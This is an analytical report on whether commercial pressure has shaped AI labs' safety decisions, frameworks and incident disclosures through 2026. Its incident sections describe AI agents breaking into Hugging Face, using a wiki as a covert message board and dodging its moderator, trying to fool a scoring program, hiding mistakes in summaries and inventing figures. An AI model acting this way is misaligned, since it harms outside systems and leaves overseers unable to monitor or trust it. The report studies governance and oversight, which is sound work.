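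The financial stakes fit this argument well, but the board's reasons for dismissing Altman fit it less well. Nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous product that others wanted to profit from. Toner herself said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023), and WilmerHale's conclusion agrees with her account. Altman's dismissal and return were not an override as defined here, because nobody set aside a safety recommendation about a particular model.

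Still, trust and safety are hard to separate here. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe the chief executive when he says a model has passed its review, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Even if WilmerHale is right that no safety concern caused the dismissal, the board could still have lost its ability to oversee safety. The choice of new directors suggests that Microsoft did not see this as the problem. At the trial, Nadella was asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. He said that he had not thought safety was the issue, and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to keep the company from blowing up.

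Nadella blamed the former directors, calling their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and he has a strong case. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare and told their largest investor almost nothing, even afterwards. Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman, but the board showed employees none of it. One specific example, such as the disputed approvals, might have persuaded some employees to wait.

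The directors had reasons for their haste and silence. According to Mowshowitz, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent the evidence as disappearing messages. A longer inquiry would have given Altman warning and time to rally support, and specific accusations might have exposed the executives who made them. But a board that expects such resistance needs to secure some support before it acts, and this one did not even have the support of its interim chief executive.

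The best explanation is that OpenAI's structure gave the directors power but neither the information nor the allies to use it. They learned about ChatGPT from social media and about what had happened in India from a chance remark. So they depended on senior executives for evidence against the chief executive, and of the two most important, Murati was soon working for his return and Sutskever regretted his removal. This explains why the board acted so abruptly and why it had so little support when employees rebelled. The directors' mistakes and the employees' shares made matters worse, but more tactful directors would still have depended on Altman for most of what they knew.

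OpenAI's own changes dealt mostly with the board's conduct and membership. In March 2024 it added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations, adopted new governance guidelines and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest. It also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which could keep the board better informed if reports reach directors without passing through management.

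None of this reduced employees' financial interest in keeping the company on good terms with its investors. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. The chapter concedes that someone would have to measure safety fairly, and that such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. A lab could also pay staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that turn into shares if its founders abandon the mission. That conversion would shrink existing shareholders' stake in the company, which gives them a reason to keep to the mission. But few investors would accept the low interest such bonds are meant to pay, and a leading lab now needs tens of billions of dollars a year.

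## Have profit and competition changed safety decisions at AI labs?

OpenAI's 2023 crisis was about whether directors could trust their chief executive, so it is weak evidence of how money affects ordinary safety decisions. Decisions about launch dates, research budgets and changes to safety frameworks are better evidence, since labs make them all the time and sometimes explain them. A decision counts as an override only if the company departed from its safety criteria or its safety staff's advice for a reason such as revenue or speed. A statement by the people who decided is strong evidence of motive, consistent accounts from several insiders are moderate evidence, and suspicious timing alone is weak evidence.

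### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The testers had about a week, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before anyone knew the results. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

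OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them but was not the best way to work. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than the company's internal standard allowed. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, and its framework at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models.

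GPT-4o is a good example of competition shortening safety work, but there is no proof that OpenAI overrode a safety decision. The evidence that OpenAI hurried because of a competitor is moderate, since several insiders described the pressure and the launch date fits their account. There is weaker evidence that it broke a rule. Its framework set no minimum time for testing, staff finished the tests, and their rating did not forbid a launch. Nobody has published a request for more time that a manager refused.

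### The computing power promised to safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. According to later press accounts, the team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power.

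Those percentages may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, not a fifth of what it bought later. Suppose it had 100 units a year when it made the promise and 200 the next year. If the team was due 20 units every year, its share of the new total should have been 10%. If it was due 20 units spread over the four years, it should have received 5 units a year, or 2.5% of the new total. A team that got 1% to 2% received far less than it was promised on the first reading and somewhat less on the second.

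Even so, this case comes closer to an override than the GPT-4o case does. The safety staff asked for a specific amount of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised, and the leadership gave it to other work. Fan and Nguyen, who study the governance of AI start-ups, count the team's departure among the results of OpenAI's internal conflict over safety. The evidence of motive is moderate. Leike was in a position to know and made the accusation under his own name, but he joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month, and no internal document has confirmed why the leadership refused. The leadership may have thought that the research needed good ideas more than computing power. That would be an honest disagreement, but a poor excuse, because OpenAI had chosen the promised amount itself.

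No one can identify a model that became more dangerous because of the missing computing power. The team was working on a problem that lay years ahead, and companies can easily cut such research because postponing it causes no immediate harm.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic in effect promised to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

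The policy matched each dangerous capability with a set of protections. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to guard it against misuse and against theft by criminals. If a model in training was about as capable as one that needed this level of security, and the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause the training. It would also withdraw a released model it could not protect and, as a last resort, delete the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company expected such steps to be rare because it thought temporary measures would usually be enough.

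In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, the July 2026 edition of the new policy.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot put the necessary safeguards in place | It restricts the model and, if necessary, pauses training | It would "strongly consider" pausing |
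| Very capable models need protection against theft by states | Anthropic requires it of itself | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | Anthropic keeps its own but may lower them | Anthropic keeps its present safeguards but need not add the stronger ones it recommends |
| Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model | It publishes summaries of its tests and safeguards | It also publishes its assessment of the overall risk and its reasons for going ahead |

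Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund describe an "escape clause" in a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

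Before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a firm promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate the work of large, first-rate research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. If every competitor with such models can already make that case, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

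Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. The race model predicts the most danger in this situation, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic commits only to considering a pause in such a race.

According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

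Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred the flexible approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, because it is supposed to hold even when competitors are close and pausing would set the company back.

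Anthropic's second reason was that the old rules gave it a motive to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that none had. An announcement that month makes this easy to believe. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely, the next threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

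Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with one that required a model to compress two years of AI progress into one, which it had previously treated as the level above. In July the company added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Models could therefore do much of Anthropic's research, short of replacing the entire research staff, without triggering the strictest recommendations. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient finding would also have moved the threshold just as its models approached it. Anthropic did publish a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, although the old rule would have required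 one only above the threshold.

Anthropic's policy rewrite is hard to describe as executives overruling the safety staff, because no launch has been shown to break the old rules and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, has spent years warning about AI risk. The evidence that competition was the motive is still stronger than in any other case, because the people who made the change gave it as their reason. They deny that profit was behind it and say that Anthropic must stay near the front for the sake of safety. But a company that only wanted revenue would have made the same change and could have given the same explanation.

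Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on how its conclusions might be wrong, including that the models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

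It is better for a company to admit that it will not keep a promise than to pretend it will. But Williams and Freund also accept that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator. A promise with only a one-in-five chance of holding would still have had some value, and Anthropic could have left it in place while adding the reports. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments that would not have depended on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability.

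The change also affects other companies, since eleven had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Once several labs judge their own risk relative to the risk others are creating anyway, they can all lower their standards together. For example, if five labs each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully say its share is small compared with the other four's combined, and all five go ahead.

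### Rules that change around a launch

Anthropic has also made smaller changes at convenient times. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic argued that the biological risk came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through clever prompts than through theft by an employee. This argument is reasonable but would have been more convincing a few months earlier, and the timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

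Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. In August, the company published its final framework without the thresholds. This was not a breach, because a draft does not bind a company, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen. But removing them left the public without the only standard it could have used to judge the model.

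Some breaches have no known connection to revenue or a launch date. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. It attributed the delay to better testing, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic judged these departures from its own criteria harmless.

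OpenAI took another route when California and Europe began to require safety frameworks by law. It kept its Preparedness Framework and wrote the separate Frontier Governance Framework for the regulators. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and found the newer one weaker in four ways:

- The newer framework leaves out the duty to halt development of a Critical model.
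- Under the older framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test models and safeguards. Under the newer one, it "may" ask for their input.
- The newer framework does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards.
- The older framework also covers models that only employees use, while the newer one deals mostly with models that OpenAI offers to others.

California can fine a company for breaking the framework it files under the law, but not for breaking a purely voluntary promise. This means OpenAI put its weaker promises in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic had done something similar in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

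The Preparedness Framework stayed in force, so publishing a second document did not override a safety decision. It is also unclear whether profit was the motive. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes at its current revenue. A more plausible worry is that a broken legal promise would help plaintiffs and embarrass the company before its stock-market listing. Careful lawyers would advise even a company with no commercial ambitions to do the same, since vague technical promises are dangerous when a court may interpret them. The law, which was meant to make companies keep their safety promises, also gave them a reason to promise less.

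Delaying a safety standard can serve the same purpose as wording it weakly. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and to adding safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 it had not updated the document for 17 months and had designated Astra as Critical without first adding those safeguards. The measures it then announced, such as isolated testing environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights, may have been good. But a lab that delays writing a standard cannot be held to it in the meantime, and it ends up choosing the standard when it most wants to launch.

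### Decisions that cost a lab money

Labs have also given up money or time for safety. In October 2026, the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed reasons to think that Anthropic was behaving like any other competitor, including its enormous computing deals, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the loss of its promise to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Dario Amodei's reply, which cited Anthropic's strict filtering of biological questions, its delay of the Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but he believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

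The Mythos case shows how hard it is to separate safety reasons from commercial ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave a group of large companies and about forty other organisations access so that they could repair their systems first, and offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic gave up wider sales of its best model while rivals were working on similar ones.

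But Anthropic also benefited from restricting Mythos. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, and the restricted release strengthened the company's relationships with some of the world's largest software buyers. If Anthropic had released Mythos widely and criminals had used it to attack a bank, the company might have faced lawsuits and an angry government. Large models are also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power loses less by limiting access to a few customers. A company with no concern for the public might therefore have made the same decision, though these advantages don't show that Anthropic was insincere.

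Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed the references to cyberattacks from its safety policy when it rewrote the policy in February. The policy therefore did not oblige Anthropic to hold Mythos back six weeks later, in April. That Anthropic did so anyway counts in its favour, and it is also a reason to be wary of judging labs by their documents.

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of a lab accepting a loss. The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The label could cost Anthropic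 far more than the contract, because it could stop military suppliers from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures and found that they looked like punishment for Anthropic's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while that case went on.

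Security and law did not favour the decision here. The government was demanding the change, and a competitor, OpenAI, quickly signed its own contract. Anthropic did benefit from the publicity: its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within days, and many AI researchers admired its stand, which helps it compete to hire them. But Anthropic could not have counted on this when it refused, and a few weeks of downloads are worth little compared with billions in lost business. The case is strong evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a large financial risk for a principle. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, since Anthropic refused two uses of a model rather than withholding the model itself.

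Anthropic adopted its new safety policy in the same week, so it gave up its promise to pause within days of defending its limits on military use. One explanation is that refusing a customer, even a very powerful one, reduces a lab's revenue, while an open-ended pause could make it fall behind the leading labs. Anthropic regards being among the leaders as necessary for everything else it wants to do.

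OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 fit this pattern, because both were short. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warnings about Astra, the company announced it would slow training while it adopted new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run ten days later, according to Not For Private Gain. In September, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from the 20th until 1 October. It described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said it now trains such models without live internet access.

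Interrupting work for about three weeks was a real sacrifice for a company that was missing its revenue targets, but OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to do it. Its models had attacked another company, which had called in the police, and a second attack would have been hard to explain to prosecutors, investors or the state attorneys general who had approved its restructuring. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop when an incident forces it to, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused one. The SSC has formally delayed two releases, which might be better evidence, but OpenAI has not explained the delays.

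On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November. This latest delay, of at least six weeks, did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

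This was an early test of Amodei's promise, made eleven days before when Anthropic listed on the stock market, to take as long as safety required. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that the shares were up 8% at $99. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not fit easily with the simple view that shareholders force a lab to hurry.

Still, the delay cost Anthropic less than postponing a launch would have. Anthropic delayed the start of training, so it could keep selling its existing models and use the computers for other work. Much of the extra work was on security, which also protects the company's most valuable secrets from competitors. Only Anthropic knew the original schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. The transfer of 100 skilled employees is more convincing because it takes people away from building the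 next product and is hard to mistake for an ordinary delay.

In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would slow every leading lab, which would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of waiting alone. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That goes further than the company's policy and seems to conflict with Kaplan's view that stopping would help no one. Perhaps Amodei meant only that Anthropic would not knowingly build something it had no hope of making safe. The promise would matter most if rivals kept building AI, but he did not say what would happen then.

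### Does a company's legal form make a difference?

If the nonprofit above OpenAI and the trust above Anthropic work as intended, these companies should make safer decisions than an ordinary corporation. Lévesque (2026) wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The report compares Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to test whether a company's legal form affects its conduct. OpenAI itself has gone from a nonprofit to a business with capped profits and then to a public benefit corporation. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and put financial interest first whenever it conflicts with that goal.

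Her explanation is that AI costs so much that every developer depends on investors. Anthropic, for instance, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Dependence on investors persuasively explains why different companies face similar pressure, but the claim that they resolve every conflict the same way is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which is a counterexample unless one assumes that it expected to profit in the end.

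Such a comparison also couldn't show that legal form makes no difference. Two companies can both be called "market-driven" even if one serves the market less eagerly. The companies also differ in how much outside money they need. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to raise much of their money from investors. If a trust makes a lab more cautious and the need for capital makes it less so, the two effects could cancel out, and the lab would behave like Google even though the trust was working.

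Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. These four areas count equally towards the total. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework omits and 100% on one that it meets to the highest standard. A firm promise ("we will") earns more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

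| Company | Overall | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

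All the scores are low, partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard from much older industries. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and a company could reach 75% by copying its peers. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing about internal audit, and most do not mention a senior executive with specific responsibility for risk, though appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough.

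The two companies overseen by a nonprofit or a trust rank first and second, averaging 33.5% against 16.2% for the other ten. If the order were random, these two would take the top two places only once in 66 times. If anything, the scores suggest that legal structure makes a difference.

The scores do not show that corporate structure causes better frameworks either. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI worried about dangerous AI from the start, which may explain both the unusual structures and the more detailed policies. If so, they would have written similar frameworks in an ordinary corporation. G42, which ranked third, had help with its framework from SaferAI, which did the scoring. This suggests that knowing what assessors look for also raises a score.

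The scores also measure what companies promise rather than what they do, as Stelling and her co-authors stress. A company with good habits scores badly if its document is short, and breaking detailed promises doesn't lower a company's score. Anthropic earned its 34% with version 2.2 of its policy, which included the promise to pause that it dropped two months after the study came out. The score was accurate when the researchers gave it, but it could not be used to predict whether Anthropic would keep the policy.

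A better test would follow a company before and after its legal form changed, and compare it with others that kept theirs. For example, researchers could count how often OpenAI shortened tests, refused its safety staff's requests or postponed a release in the two years before and after its October 2025 restructuring, and do the same for Google. But most of those records are private. OpenAI's models have also become much more dangerous since 2025, so a rise in postponed releases might be due to that danger rather than the restructuring.

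## What safety information have AI labs published late or not at all?

Most of what the public knows about an AI lab's failures comes from the lab itself, which decides how soon to disclose them and what to leave out. In the best-documented case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability.

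### Who knew about the break-in, and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (The Record) and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cover the July announcements.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff noticed or decided | What the public learned |
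|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and advise that they need not stop it | – |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down | – |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | – |
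| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI notices | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | – |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, staff stop the tests, find evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved and inform Hugging Face | – |
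| 21 July | – | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | – | OpenAI adds that the models also used accounts on four other services |
| Early August | – | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the trouble began in May |
| 26 August | – | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside reviewers publish theirs |

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in, but it told the public a day after finding the evidence. By contrast, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems in 2023, it told employees that April but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

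The warnings in May and June are harder to excuse, because staff noticed something and the tests continued. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. This is believable, because the team that saw the message board in May and the staff who answered the alert in June each knew part of what was happening, as Boeing's engineers did.

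Some OpenAI employees had asked for closer monitoring before the break-in. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), describes emails in which two of them warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say no extra precautions followed. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has slowed some of its development.

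If the Times is right, this comes closer to an override than the GPT-4o launch did, because employees put a specific worry in writing and executives gave speed as their reason for going ahead. The reporters saw the warnings, but their article doesn't make clear whether they also saw the executives' reply or whether the two employees worked on safety. Not For Private Gain notes OpenAI's acknowledgment that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning "did not run" on these tests. Their absence probably mattered, since OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

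OpenAI's first announcement was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the 19 July alert. The announcement left out that employees had seen related behaviour eight weeks earlier. Early notices inevitably have gaps, and OpenAI called its findings preliminary, so taking another five weeks over the full report seems reasonable.

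### How much the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July and is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

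OpenAI had said publicly that the models attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the reviewers found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them. Trying to fool the scoring program is more worrying than looking for answers, so the review was useful.

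But OpenAI chose the dates that the review covered. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Sam Altman that the reviewers could not look into the May message boards or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents defied users, broke out of tests or faked results.

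It is uncertain whether OpenAI will allow that. Around the end of September, it dismissed three members of its safety team, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the review. The three say they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR.

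### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

OpenAI also knew, and kept quiet, about its agents using a little-visited German wiki for programmers as a message board. The agents made more than 15,000 edits there from May 2026. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the site in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray AI agents. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story of 4 September, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. They may have known for longer. US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that the researchers' findings suggest OpenAI found out by June and cut off the agents' access.

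OpenAI gave its reasons the next day, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints them in full. The company said it had treated misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals or instructions) as a research question to discuss in papers and system cards. It considered the wiki similar to cases it had already described, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

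OpenAI had written in a system card about agents using the internet in unintended ways, and the wiki incident was not a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. But a general remark in a system card doesn't help the people who run the affected site. In June, the wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' pages while the agents made backups to get around him, and a message from OpenAI would have helped him.

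Reuters' four anonymous sources also say that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into more of this activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI says the claim that its lawyers discouraged investigation is false, and these conflicting accounts settle little. The wiki was not an isolated case, however. OpenAI has acknowledged several incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

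### Deadlines for bad news

Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published six reports and a procedure for disclosing such incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Any employee can now flag an incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it.

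According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases of unexpected model behaviour within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no deadline. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The lack of a deadline leaves OpenAI free to delay its worst news, which a company has the most reason to delay, although the most serious cases also take the longest to understand.

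The first six reports would have missed the shorter targets by a wide margin. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the incidents:

| Incident | Discovered | Days until publication on 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts unrelated instructions into its task summaries | 9 August | 38 |
| A model hides mistakes from the user in its summaries | 9 July | 69 |
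| A model uses someone's exposed access key, then invents figures | 25 May | 114 |
| A model uploads a file to the internet so that it can cite it | 25 May | 114 |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes what seems to be the last incident and dates it to October 2025. If it is the same incident, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and nearly four more to tell anyone. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

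### Models that only the lab uses

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Labs normally publish a system card when they launch a model, so the public may never get one for a model that is only used internally. Without one, outsiders don't know that the model exists, which systems employees let it access, how it performed in safety tests or how often it exceeded its limits.

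Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. He also asked how OpenAI had classified the Hugging Face models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar listed all these questions as unanswered. The answers would be counts, dates and classifications, which would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor.

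In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. About two months later, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company disclosed that limited internal use of the model had revealed "unwanted behavior" that its usual tests had not caught. Staff may have seen the behaviour only after the announcement, so the delay is weak evidence of concealment. The disclosure better supports the idea that tests designed for a public launch can miss problems that appear when a model works alone for a long time, as labs increasingly have their models do.

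Two newer kinds of document contain some of this information. Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that only its employees use, and at least two of OpenAI's six September reports are about unreleased models. Each company decides which models to include.

### Late and missing system cards

Labs have sometimes published safety results well after releasing a model to the public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. Google justified the delay by saying that the first release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety, but anyone could sign up to use it. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul.

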